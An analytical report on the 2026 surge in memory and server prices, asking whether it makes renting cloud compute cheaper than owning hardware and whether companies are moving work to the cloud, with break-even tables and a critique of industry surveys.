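Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects memory to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and can't yet see when supply will catch up with demand. Micron knows its order book better than outsiders do, but it also gains when customers fear a long shortage, because they sign longer contracts.

TrendForce's forecasts have become more favourable to buyers. In July it expected server DRAM prices to rise every quarter through the second half of 2027. On 18 November it forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). By 27 November its main scenario was that prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's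 *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In its pessimistic scenario, prices start falling one quarter earlier, according to DoNews' *DRAM需求不确定性上升，2027下半年价格或转跌* (2026), an automated news brief.

The change is due to demand. Some cloud providers began to cut orders for server memory and storage in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Other providers quickly took the DRAM but not all of the flash, and TrendForce now expects a glut of flash and falling prices in 2027. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) lists the worries behind the caution: US policy could slow data-centre construction, Nvidia might change how it helps finance neoclouds, and international tensions could restrict where advanced chips go.

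Memory shortages have usually ended in gluts. High prices lead every maker to build factories at the same time, and these then open together, often after demand has cooled. Deloitte says price surges usually last 12 to 18 months, and this one has already lasted more than a year. But Deloitte argues that this cycle is different because advanced factories take longer to build and cost more, and that tight supply could last until 2029 or 2030 if hyperscalers keep buying.

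A glut could come before those factories start production, because buyers with large stocks can suddenly stop ordering. Part of the demand in 2026 came from companies stocking up for 2027. Take-or-pay contracts would reduce memory makers' loss of income, but they wouldn't increase the need for memory. Goldman Sachs seems to take both a glut and a shortage seriously. In November it cut its price targets for Samsung and SK hynix shares, even though it thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years.

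TrendForce's main scenario seems the most reasonable basis for planning, though its forecasting record in 2025 suggests a wide margin of error. Even if the scenario is right, server DRAM prices would have to fall by more than 80% to return to their mid-2025 level.

Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research advises companies to choose carefully which equipment to upgrade and which to keep longer. TrendForce forecasts that memory will cost about 13% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, so keeping an old server for one more year would save nothing on the price of its replacement. A company would have to keep the old server well into 2028 to benefit from cheaper memory.

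## Does dearer hardware make renting the cheaper choice?

Higher hardware prices make renting relatively cheaper only if rents rise by a smaller percentage than the cost of owning. Cloud providers buy hardware too, so their rents may rise as much or more.

Suppose the example server costs 45% more, the top of the range of increases that AI server makers were adding to signed orders in 2026. At $580,000, the purchase costs about $145,300 a year instead of $100,200. Power, space, repairs and staff still cost $60,000 a year, so an available GPU-hour costs $2.93 instead of $2.29, a rise of 28%. The table shows the break-even point at this higher price for different rents.

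| Case | Rent per GPU-hour | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | $4.00 | 57% |
| Rent stays the same | $4.00 | 73% |
| The provider pays only 15% more for hardware and raises rent in line with its costs | $4.38 | 67% |
| Rent rises by 28%, as much as the cost of owning | $5.13 | 57% |
| Rent rises by 38% | $5.52 | 53% |

If the server's price rises by $180,000 and the rent stays at $4.00, renting becomes cheaper than buying for a company that expects to keep the server busy 65% of the time. If the rent also rises by 38%, the case for buying is stronger than it was before either increase. Both cases are plausible, since in 2026 AWS raised the price of one way of reserving GPUs by 38% within about six months and said it would keep its other prices fixed.

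The 15% case is also realistic. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's biggest customers will pay over 15% more for AI servers from early 2027. But that figure and the 45% cover different orders at different times, so the true gap between large and small buyers may be narrower.

### Why a provider's costs may rise less

Large providers can buy hardware more cheaply, partly because their supply agreements limit increases in memory prices. They also have many servers bought before prices rose. If a provider replaces a fifth of its servers each year and new ones cost three times as much, the average purchase price of its servers is 40% higher after one year and 80% higher after two. The average rises faster if the provider is also expanding.

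A provider that bought its hardware before prices rose can keep rents low, but it doesn't have to. OVHcloud, a French provider, did pass on some of the benefit. It planned to raise prices by only 2–6% for services it had set up between 2021 and 2025, according to Telecompaper's *OVHcloud announces new price rises on surge in memory costs*. A company that already owns servers has the same advantage, because what it paid for them doesn't change.

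Cheap financing also saves a buyer more when hardware is more expensive. At the old price, the example server would cost a buyer with a 13% cost of capital 30 cents more per GPU-hour than a buyer with a 5% cost of capital. At the new price, it would cost 44 cents more. A profitable hyperscaler can usually raise money more cheaply than a small company, but a neocloud with large debts may not be able to.

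Dearer hardware also makes idle hours more expensive. A company that keeps its servers busy half the time now pays $1.29 more for each useful GPU-hour, while a provider that pools 100 customers with partly overlapping demand, as in the earlier example, pays only 97 cents more. If the provider raises its $4.00 rent by that amount, break-even utilisation is 59%, barely above the original 57%. Pooling therefore saves more money when hardware is expensive, but on its own it gives few companies a new reason to rent. Providers are also trying to reduce their own idle time. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* reported that Amazon was doing this with its own staff.

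### Higher costs or scarcity?

Rents for AI chips can rise because providers pay more for hardware or because customers compete for too few chips. The difference matters to a buyer because a rise caused by scarcity can disappear as soon as demand weakens, while expensive hardware stays on the provider's books for years.

AWS raised some prices and cut others. In mid-2025 it cut prices for some GPU servers by up to 45%, according to TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains*. The cuts applied particularly to on-demand rental and Savings Plans. They did not apply to Capacity Blocks, which customers use to reserve GPUs in advance for a set period, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*.

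AWS then raised the price of Capacity Blocks twice. In January 2026 the hourly price of a server with eight H200s rose from $34.61 to $39.80 in most regions, according to Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*. In July it rose to $47.76, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, for a total increase of 38%.

Scarcity probably accounts for most of this. In the example, even a 45% rise in the purchase price raises the full cost of a GPU-hour by only 28%, and a buyer as large as AWS should face a smaller increase. AWS also raised rents on older chips, most of which it presumably bought before memory prices jumped. Renting eight H100s in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour in March 2025 and $41.53 after July 2026, a rise of 32%.

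Other details of the price list suggest scarcity. AWS charged 10% more for H100s in most of its US regions than in London or Tokyo, where electricity is hardly cheaper. It also left the price of Trainium, its own AI chip, unchanged in July, according to The Next Web. Trainium needs HBM too, so if AWS were simply passing on memory costs, it would probably have raised Trainium's price as well. However, AWS has a reason to keep Trainium cheap, because it wants customers to switch to it. AWS attributes the changes to supply and demand.

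At Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, higher costs seem to explain more of the increase. From October it raised on-demand prices by 17–21% for selected Nvidia GPUs, by 25% for some servers without GPUs and by about 41% for memory, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. The increases are largest where memory makes up most of the cost, which is consistent with Nebius passing on higher memory costs. The Information found that rising server prices had led many cloud providers to charge AI developers more.

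Silicon Data's rental figures for the B200 help separate the two causes. Between May and November, spot rents rose 28%, while rents under two-year contracts rose 14%. If higher hardware costs were the only cause, both should have risen about as much, since a provider has to recover the same cost either way. The gap suggests that customers were paying extra to get chips immediately and expected the shortage to ease.

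With the example's costs, a provider whose hardware had become 22% more expensive would need to raise rents by 14%. The Financial Times reported a similar rise in GPU server prices, of 20–30%, so perhaps half of the rise in spot rents reflected hardware costs and the other half scarcity. This split is rough, because contracts of different lengths also differ in other ways, but it fits what happened in late November, when unsold servers appeared and rents fell while server makers were still raising prices.

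AWS cut its on-demand price for eight H100s from $98.32 to $55.04 an hour. For a company that could own the same hardware at the example's cost, that cut alone would have raised break-even utilisation from 19% to 33%, and the more expensive server would raise it further, to 43%. Both changes favour renting, but only for customers who can rent a server at the on-demand price. When a provider keeps its price fixed during a shortage, customers willing to pay it may find nothing left to rent. AWS does keep some capacity free for on-demand use, according to InfoQ, but evidently not enough for everyone.

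### What happened to ordinary servers?

Rents for ordinary servers rose most at the cheapest hosts. In April, Hetzner, a German company known for low prices, raised prices for both new and existing customers, by 30–37% for cloud servers in Germany and Finland, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hetzner to raise prices by up to 37 percent from April 1*. In June it raised prices again for new orders, by an average of 99% for cloud servers in Germany and 158% in the US, according to heise's *Up to 200 percent* (2026). The increases varied by server type, with entry-level servers going up by 30–38% and some other types by 107–204%, according to webhosting.today (2026).

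In *Standardization and price adjustment of our server products effective 15 June 2026* (2026), Hetzner blamed its price increases on a "massive increase in procurement costs". That explanation is plausible for Germany. On Patel and Nishball's figures, hardware makes up about 58% of the cost of an ordinary server in colocation, so the total would rise by 116% if hardware prices tripled. Hardware costs alone can't easily explain the 158% increase in the US, so Hetzner may also have decided that its US prices were too low.

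OVHcloud underestimated how much prices would rise. In November 2025 its head, Octave Klaba, expected the prices of some cloud services to rise 5–10% by mid-2026, according to ITdaily's *OVH*. *Grand prix* (Sayer, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OVHcloud announced increases of 40–87% for its latest servers and 26–37% for most older ones. Klaba explained that the company has to order hardware over the next 12 months without a guaranteed price and without knowing how much customers will want.

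The hyperscalers have moved much less, and later.

| Provider | Ordinary servers affected | Increase | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzner | Cloud servers in Germany and Finland | 30–37% | April 2026 |
| Hetzner | New cloud servers in Germany | 99% on average | June 2026 |
| OVHcloud | Latest servers | 40–87% | September 2026; October for renewals |
| Nebius | Some servers without GPUs | 25% | October 2026 |
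| Azure | Most types in seven regions | 8–17% | February 2027 |
| Azure | Oldest types, worldwide | 25% | February 2027 |

The Azure figures are from *Azure capacity constraints in Europe* (Kinane, 2026). Microsoft says it wants prices to be more consistent between regions, to reflect local market conditions and to support investment. The largest regional increase, 17%, is in Ireland, where Azure is short of power and space for data centres. Kinane also reads the 25% increase as a way to move customers off server types that Microsoft will soon retire. Memory costs therefore explain at most part of the price increases.

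In January 2026, Google doubled some charges for moving data out of its cloud in North America, from 4 to 8 cents per gigabyte, according to TechTarget. The change affects private connections between Google's cloud and other networks, so it raises the cost of combining owned and rented servers, but not the price of computing itself. By early December, customers of the three largest providers had therefore seen no increase in the price of ordinary servers comparable to the increases at Hetzner and OVHcloud.

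One reason is that the hyperscalers' prices were already higher. In late November, a small server with 8 gigabytes of memory cost about $50 a month at Google, $52 at Azure and $57 at AWS in the US, according to vmprices' *2 vCPU 8 GB VM price*. Suppose a cheap host charges $20 for a similar server and a hyperscaler charges $60, and both add $10 to cover more expensive memory. The cheap host's price rises by 50% and the hyperscaler's by 17%. Klaba made a similar point when he said OVHcloud used to be up to three times cheaper than its competitors and would now be twice as cheap if they didn't raise their own prices.

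### Buying an ordinary server at the new price

The memory-heavy server from the previous section tripled in price from $20,000 to $60,000. Suppose a company pays $5,000 a year to run it for five years and could rent a similar one for $2.00 an hour. At the old price, owning cost $1.14 an hour and break-even utilisation was 57%. The table shows break-even utilisation after the server's price doubles or triples.

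| Rent | Server costs $40,000 | Server costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, $2.00 | 86% | None: renting is always cheaper |
| Up 17%, $2.34 | 73% | 98% |
| Up 99%, $3.98 | 43% | 57% |

Renting is now clearly cheaper than owning at a hyperscaler that hasn't raised its prices. If a host has doubled its rents, as Hetzner did in Germany, the tripled server price leaves the break-even point unchanged, and a smaller rise in the server price would favour owning.

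This is the best support for the claim that expensive hardware should push companies into the cloud, but it applies only to companies that need to buy a server now. A company that already has a working server pays only $0.57 an hour to run it, so it should keep it unless the server is busy less than about 29% of the time or has a high resale value.

The other limit is that an on-demand rent can change during the five years the company would have owned the server. A server that is bought for $60,000 and always busy costs $2.29 an hour. If the hyperscaler replaces its old servers with expensive ones and the rent averages more than $2.29 an hour over those five years, buying would have been cheaper.

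### When the server arrives late

Hardware shortages may push companies to rent even when owning would cost less, because they can't use a server that hasn't arrived. In December 2025 Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said that the availability of memory was as much of a concern as its price, according to Constellation Research's *Memory price surge may crimp on-premise AI, data center deployments* (2026). John Colgrove, the founder of the storage maker Pure Storage, expected customers to move towards his company's subscription plan because new equipment was hard to get. Both men's companies sell hardware, and Colgrove also gains if customers subscribe, but Dell has little reason to exaggerate its own supply problems.

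Suppose the $580,000 server would take eight months to arrive and then be busy 90% of the time. The company values a useful GPU-hour at $6.00 and can rent one for $4.00. It loses about $10,500 in benefit each month it waits instead of renting. Once the server arrives, owning saves only about $3,900 a month compared with renting. The eight-month wait therefore cancels out the first 21 months of savings.

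The company does best to order the server and rent until it arrives. The delay then leads to eight months of renting rather than a permanent move to the cloud. If the project lasts less than eight months, the company should rent or do without, whatever the server costs.

This plan works only if the company can rent for a short time. In *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026), Aran Khanna says that getting access to a B300 takes a two-year commitment with 25–30% of the price paid upfront. His company, Archera, insures such commitments, so he has an interest in making the terms sound harsh. If the terms are as he describes, renting eight GPUs for two years at the example's $4.00 per GPU-hour would cost about $561,000, almost as much as the server, with $140,000–168,000 due at the start. If the company's own server arrived after eight months, it would pay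 for both for another 16, so it would make more sense to put off the purchase. A temporary delay can therefore lead to two years of renting, even for a company that would rather own.

Delays also affect the cloud. By October AWS had sold a good part of its large blocks of capacity for 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). A company that wants thousands of GPUs may therefore wait longer for AWS than for Dell. One that wants ten ordinary servers is more likely to get them quickly from the cloud, because it can rent them in any of several regions or from another provider. Delivery times therefore favour renting only for buyers who would wait longer for hardware than for cloud capacity.

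### Who should rent at these prices?

The case for renting is clearest for a company that needs ordinary servers with a lot of memory, has no old ones it can keep using and can rent from a hyperscaler at an unchanged price. An Azure reservation can also protect the company from later increases, because it fixes the price for one or three years, according to Kinane. A customer in Ireland who reserves before February 2027 should therefore avoid the 17% increase. A savings plan doesn't offer this protection, because the customer pays the current rate.

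OVHcloud let existing customers keep their old prices for up to four years if they paid in advance by October. At an 8% cost of capital, paying for four years upfront is worthwhile if the price would otherwise rise by more than about a sixth and the customer needs the server for all four years.

Renting also suits companies that need AI chips for only a year or two. Suppose a company needs the example server for two years and could rent it under a contract for $4.00 per GPU-hour. When the server cost $400,000, buying was cheaper if the company could resell it for more than about $8,000. At $580,000, the company has to resell it for more than about $218,000, or 38% of the purchase price. That is quite possible while chips are scarce, but a company that counts on it is betting that the shortage will last.

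Owning still makes sense for a company that will keep AI chips busy more than about three quarters of the time for five years, even if on-demand rents stay at $4.00. If the company would otherwise pay the higher rents of late 2026, owning makes sense at lower use. But it needs a firm price and a reliable delivery date, which a large company is more likely to get. A company might reasonably buy its AI servers and rent its ordinary ones, because ordinary servers have risen far more in price.

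## Are companies moving from their own servers to rented ones?

Companies are renting far more computing power than a year ago, but they are also buying more servers. Some have rented because hardware was too expensive or too slow to arrive. There is little evidence so far that many have moved existing work to the cloud for those reasons, despite Jassy's remark about a "further impetus".

Cloud revenue can grow even if no company moves from its own servers to rented ones. Existing customers may use more computing power, and an AI start-up that has never owned a server may rent thousands. A company counts as moving only if it rents computing power for work that its own servers used to do, or would have done if it could have bought hardware on the old terms.

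### Cloud revenue

AWS's revenue grew by 28% in the first quarter of 2026, about 37% in the second and 39% in the third, its fastest growth since late 2021, according to ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026). Its two main competitors grew faster. The third-quarter figures are from Haranas' *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026).

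| Provider | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | A year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | $33.0 billion | 39% |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | $22.4 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $15.2 billion | 103% |

These totals combine spending by AI laboratories and ordinary companies. Anthropic, one of the laboratories, has an agreement with AWS for over $100 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would bring in roughly $2.5 billion a quarter, or about a fifth of AWS's $13 billion increase. Over five years, it would be nearly two fifths. Anthropic may still be spending below the average rate, but AWS has other AI customers too.

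Figures for the whole market have the same problem. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put spending on cloud infrastructure at $168 billion in the third quarter, up 55%. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX have entered Synergy's list of the ten largest providers. If a bank buys tokens from Anthropic, and Anthropic rents the chips from AWS, the total may include both payments for the same computing.

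Jassy said in October that AWS's core computing and storage revenue was growing at its fastest rate in several years, which is better evidence of migration. The largest providers had barely raised their prices for ordinary servers, so most of that growth probably came from greater use. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, also reported strong growth in AI and core services.

But AI increases the use of core services too, because AI agents run ordinary software and store data. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said that AI workloads "pull the rest of the business along with them". If he is right, core services could grow quickly without any company closing a server room.

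### Server sales

Sales of ordinary servers have not collapsed, which might have happened if companies were abandoning their own hardware. Dell Technologies (2026) reported record revenue of $15.0 billion from traditional servers and networking in the quarter to the end of October, up 235% from a year earlier.

Higher prices account for a lot of that. The table shows how the number of servers Dell sold would have changed under different assumptions about its average price, ignoring networking.

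| Rise in average price | Change in number of servers |
|---|---|
| 33.5% (the market average in the second quarter) | +151% |
| 100% | +68% |
| 200% | +12% |

If CPU servers have at least tripled in price, as the Financial Times's source said, Dell may have sold hardly any more of them than a year before. The mix of servers has also changed. Dell's fastest-growing traditional servers are CPU machines that help run AI models and cost about twice as much as a typical business server, according to *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元* (杨, 2026). Dell's Jeff Clarke also cited the replacement of old equipment, security rules and companies' need to free up power and space.

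HPE's server revenue rose 95% to $8.8 billion in the same quarter, according to *HPE Posts Its Fastest Revenue Growth on Record* (Faisal, 2026). That figure includes AI servers, and LeMagIT's *Résultats financiers : le sursaut de HPE* (2026) attributes part of the increase to a better supply of GPUs.

HPE's sales through resellers are more informative, because resellers mostly serve ordinary companies. *HPE CEO Antonio Neri On 'Amazing' Channel Performance* (Burke, 2026) reports that these sales rose 99% in HPE's cloud and AI division, which includes servers. The exact rate is doubtful because HPE's companywide figures are inconsistent. HPE said that partner sales grew 119% and total revenue grew 50%. That would have raised the partners' share of revenue by about 21 percentage points, but HPE reported an increase of three points. Still, there is no sign in these figures that ordinary companies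 have stopped buying.

The research firm IDC counts servers as well as revenue. The table combines its figures for the second quarter of 2026 from 金融界's *IDC数据：全球服务器市场规模2026Q2达1663亿美元，创历史新高* (2026) with the previous year's total of $109.4 billion from ServerNews' *Квартальные продажи серверов обновили рекорд* (2026).

| Type of server | Revenue | Change in revenue | Change in average price | Change in units |
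|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPUs | $87.4 billion | +28% | +44% | −11% |
| Without GPUs or other accelerators | $51.4 billion | +56% | +33.5% | +17% |
| All, including other accelerators | $166.3 billion | +52% | +32% | +15% |

Subtracting revenue for both kinds of accelerated server from the total leaves $51.4 billion for servers without accelerators, up 56% from about $33.0 billion a year earlier. Since prices rose 33.5%, this implies a 17% rise in units.

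IDC's total includes the servers that cloud providers buy. Telecompaper's *Global server spend up 52% to record USD 166 bln in Q2* (2026) attributes the surge to investment in AI by hyperscalers and other large cloud providers. If a company rents servers instead of buying ten new ones to replace its old ones, its provider may buy eight or ten, and the world total hardly changes. Worldwide sales therefore can't show whether companies are moving to the cloud.

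Sales figures also depend on what manufacturers can deliver. Component shortages had already slowed growth in the first quarter, according to *AI drives global server sales past $122bn* (Davison, 2026). If a company ordered a server in January and rented one until its own arrived in August, the sales figures would count it as a buyer in August, even though it had rented for most of the year.

### Where companies run their work

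In the Uptime Institute's annual survey, run in April and May 2026, Donnellan and colleagues asked companies to estimate what percentage of their total IT ran in each of several types of location. The 295 companies that answered reported an average of 46% in third-party sites and 44% in data centres they owned. Third-party sites had the larger share for the first time in the survey. Dubie (2026) reported the result in *Most corporate IT is off premises*, a headline that also appears in Uptime's own report.

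Uptime's own figures show that the headline is wrong. Companies still ran 54% of their IT on their own sites, including the remaining 10%, which ran in server closets and IT rooms.

An even larger share probably ran on servers that companies owned. Uptime's third-party category includes colocation, where the company usually owns the servers. Colocation and the public cloud together made up 31%, and software services and hosting made up the other 15%. If colocation accounted for half of the 31%, companies would own the servers behind about 70% of their IT.

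The percentages are averages of companies' answers, not shares of total computing capacity. If nine companies each rented all 100 of their servers and a tenth owned all 10,000 of its servers, the average would be 90% rented, although the tenth company's own servers would make up 92% of the total. The survey also leaves out companies that have only ever rented, because it covers only those that operate data centres.

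The company-owned share was falling long before memory prices rose, so hardware prices in 2026 can't explain the earlier decline. The 44% includes small "edge" data centres, which companies place close to users or machinery. Without those, companies' own data centres held 58% of IT in 2020, 48% in 2023, 45% in 2025 and 38% in 2026.

They might explain why it sped up. The share fell by seven percentage points in the last year, compared with fewer than three a year between 2020 and 2025. Part of the recent drop reflects a shift to edge sites, and with those included the share fell five points, from 49% to 44%. If companies' answers typically differ from the average by 30 points, chance alone could produce a change of about five points between two surveys of this size. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence for Jassy's claim, and the two-point gap between 46% and 44% could easily be chance.

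Companies' own data centres can also grow while their share of capacity falls. Uptime Institute's *As capacity demands surge, operators rethink cloud strategies* (2026) reports that in each year from 2021 to 2025, between 58% and 67% of companies with data centres said the capacity of those data centres, in megawatts, was growing. No more than 13% said it was shrinking. If a company expands its own capacity from 60 units to 66 and its rented capacity from 40 to 84, its owned share falls from 60% to 44%, even if it has moved nothing from its own servers to rented ones.

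Companies expect little further change. They forecast that in 2028 third-party sites will have 48% of their IT and that server closets and IT rooms will fall to 8%, which would leave 44% in company-owned data centres. Donnellan and colleagues add that companies have often overestimated how much they would move. The most common obstacles to using the cloud are data security and regulation, which a lower relative price for renting would not remove. In 2026, 68% of respondents mentioned data security, up from 60% in 2024, and 55% mentioned regulation, up from 44%.

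### Work that leaves the cloud

Other surveys report companies moving work out of the public cloud, which is called repatriation. Uptime's survey in late 2025 found that 40% of operators had repatriated at least one application in the past year. Wakefield Research asked about AI work in a survey for the software company Cloudera, reported by Davison (2026) in *SA companies are shunning public cloud for AI workloads*. The research firm Omdia did a similar survey for Schneider Electric, according to Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns*. The consultancy SlashData asked software developers whether their employers had moved into or out of the public cloud, and concluded that repatriation was less common than people assume, according to Netzwoche's *Die Public Cloud ist noch lange nicht am Ende* (2026).

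| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime, for itself | 189 companies with data centres | Moved any production application from the public cloud to their own data centre or colocation in the past 12 months | 40% |
| Wakefield, for Cloudera | 1,500 IT architects and cloud managers in nine markets | Have moved at least some AI work from the public cloud to a private cloud or on-premises | 66% |
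| Omdia, for Schneider Electric | Managers and technical staff in Europe, North America and Asia-Pacific | Choose company-owned, on-premises equipment for at least part of their AI | 55% |
| SlashData, in the Developer Nation survey | More than 3,000 cloud developers, with results for those whose employers changed their infrastructure in the past 12 months | Moved from their own infrastructure to the public cloud | 31% |
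| | | Moved from the public cloud to a private cloud | 28% |
| | | Moved from the public cloud to on-premises | 24% |

The words "any" and "at least some" make the first two results look more dramatic than they are. If 66% of companies each took one AI workload in twenty out of the public cloud, they would all answer yes, but only about 3% of the work would have moved. Some of the moved work may still run on rented machines, because a provider can host a private cloud.

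Cloudera sells software that companies can run on their own servers, so it benefits if repatriation looks popular. Its survey results differ widely between countries, from 43% in Singapore to 83% in South Africa. Even in South Africa, slightly more respondents planned to increase cloud spending over the next two years (28%) than to invest more in on-premises equipment (26%), though the most common plan was to combine the two (31%).

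The 55% figure from Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment for data centres, measures where companies run AI. It would include a company that bought a GPU server for its first AI project and moved nothing out of the cloud. The scale is often small. Only a little over half of the respondents had more than $500,000 to spend on AI in 2026, and the example AI server costs $580,000 after the price rise. Their main reasons for using their own equipment were privacy and security (30%), reliability (22%) and regulation (21%), so many of them may accept a higher cost.

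SlashData's figures show little evidence of a mass departure from the cloud and no strong movement towards it. Between 28% and 52% of these employers moved work out of the public cloud, compared with 31% that moved work in. The first figure is a range because the two groups that moved work out can overlap. The share of moves from the public cloud to on-premises was 23% in both Western Europe and North America, despite Europe's debate about its dependence on American providers.

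SlashData asked people who develop for the cloud, while Uptime asked people who run data centres, and each group is more likely to know about the kind of computing it works with. The most useful result may be the change over time in Uptime's survey, in which fewer companies reported moving applications to the public cloud in late 2025 than a year earlier, while repatriation held steady. But most of the rise in hardware prices came after that survey, so it doesn't show how companies responded.

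### What companies do when hardware is expensive

Two executives have directly linked the shortage to renting. Ryan Sheehan of the reseller SHI said that rising hardware costs had led many customers into "a rushed push to some public cloud workloads" to test AI. Those customers are now reconsidering because of what they pay for tokens, according to *Memory And AI Server ‘Crisis’ Can Be Solved With VMware* (Haranas, 2026). James Rowell of Backblaze, which rents out storage, said his company had gained customers who couldn't get enough storage for their own sites, according to *IT基础设施短缺将持续至2027年底，企业如何渡过难关* (CBINEWS, 2026).

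Both accounts support Jassy, although each man has something to sell. Sheehan's is more interesting because SHI makes money equipping companies' own data centres, so it has little reason to exaggerate a rush to the cloud. But the customers he describes are testing AI, and some already want to leave the cloud.

Many companies can avoid buying or renting more servers by making better use of the ones they have. CBINEWS cites the analyst Matt Kimball, who says that companies use only 20–30% of the capacity of many servers they have divided into virtual machines. A company with twenty servers at 25% utilisation could in principle do twice as much work on them by raising utilisation to 50%. In practice, servers often run out of memory while their processors still have plenty of spare capacity, and adding memory has become very expensive.

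VMware, which makes software for dividing servers into virtual machines, offers a partial solution by keeping frequently used data in DRAM and moving the rest to cheaper flash storage. Krish Prasad, who runs the VMware business at its owner, Broadcom, says customers can cut the DRAM they need by 40–50%. DRAM accounts for $48,000 of the memory-heavy server's current $60,000 cost, so this would save $19,200–24,000 before the cost of the flash and the software. Prasad says applications run just as well, but flash is much slower than DRAM, so a program that constantly uses all its data would probably slow down.

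Kimball also advises keeping servers for six or seven years, well beyond the average of about three and a half that Uptime found. If a company that has been replacing a fifth of its servers every year decides to keep each one for seven years instead of five, it can stop buying servers for two years without moving any work to the cloud.

According to CBINEWS, Gartner suggests using second-hand servers and equipment returned at the end of a lease. Neil Anderson of World Wide Technology, a large reseller, suggests starting AI projects in the public cloud or at a neocloud and accepting that full-scale use may come later. A company that postpones a project neither buys nor rents, so high prices can reduce the total amount of computing as well as move some of it to rented servers.

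Other companies respond by buying sooner. CBINEWS reports that delivery times have grown from 30–45 days to between six and 18 months. Phillip Privett of TD SYNNEX, a distributor, tells companies that want GPUs in a year to order them now. Early in the shortage, SHI told customers not to panic-buy, which suggests that some were doing so. Early orders raise server sales for a while, and sales may then drop even if nobody moves to the cloud.

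### What would show that prices caused a move?

A good test would compare companies whose servers were due for replacement when prices were high with companies whose servers were not. Companies that need to replace servers have to face the new prices, while those with two-year-old machines can mostly ignore them. But companies often reconsider the cloud when their servers wear out, even at normal prices, so the test also needs figures from before the price rise.

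| Share of companies' own computing that moved to the cloud | Servers due for replacement | Servers not due | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9% | 4% | 5 points |
| 2026 | 15% | 7% | 8 points |

The cloud's general popularity, including the appeal of its AI services, would affect both groups of companies. The normal effect of having old servers is five points, so the extra three points in 2026 would be the best estimate of the effect of expensive and scarce hardware. Simply comparing 15% with 9% would suggest an effect of six points, twice as large.

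If rising server prices made companies switch to renting, they should have moved more of their memory-heavy work than their other work, because the servers that run it rose most in price. They should also have moved it mainly to providers that had kept their rents steady. If work went equally to hosts such as Hetzner, which had raised their rents sharply, price was probably not the main reason.

To tell whether high prices or slow delivery led companies to rent, researchers would need the quotes and delivery dates those companies received. Some buyers had a fixed price but faced a long wait, while others could get a server quickly if they paid more. If the first group rented much more than the second, slow delivery mattered more than price. Knowing whether companies gave up their rented servers once their own arrived would also help.

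AWS could supply some of this evidence. It knows roughly when customers began moving work from their own data centres and how much computing they now use, and it could publish totals without naming anyone. Researchers would still need to ask those customers how many of their own servers they had switched off, because a company that rents more but keeps all its old machines running has expanded its computing without moving any of it.

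## Do economies of scale explain why a few companies own most rented compute?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take about 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. Economies of scale could explain this only if computing keeps getting cheaper to provide even at very large sizes, so that smaller rivals can't match the largest firms' costs. If a provider a tenth the size of Amazon's cloud business can run a server for nearly the same cost, scale may explain why small companies rent, but not why they rent from so few firms.

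### Who has the most computing power?

The answer depends on whether one counts money, buildings or chips.

| What is counted | Date | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on cloud infrastructure services | Third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% |
| Capacity of all data centres | End of 2025 | Hyperscale operators 48%, companies' own sites 32%, other colocation 20% |
| Computing power of AI chips | End of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71% |

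The first two rows are Synergy's figures, from Haranas and from Oladimeji (2026), in *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity*. The third is Epoch AI's estimate.

Spending is the closest measure of rented compute, but it includes the software that providers sell on top of their hardware. The capacity figure includes a lot of computing that nobody rents. In an older release, *On-Premise Data Center Capacity Being Increasingly Dwarfed by Hyperscalers and Colocation Companies*, Synergy Research Group's hyperscale category covered 19 firms, including search, social network, online retail and games companies.

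The chip estimate has the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by who owns them, regardless of who uses them, and it includes Meta, which had no cloud division when Epoch made the estimate. Google held about 25% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but it divides its chips between cloud customers, its own AI models and products such as search. Epoch also compares chips by their peak speed, which can differ from the useful work they do.

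The five companies' share of AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, while the three largest clouds' share of spending hardly changed over a similar period. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the clouds' share at 61%, 62% and 63% in the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the latest shares add up to 61% again.

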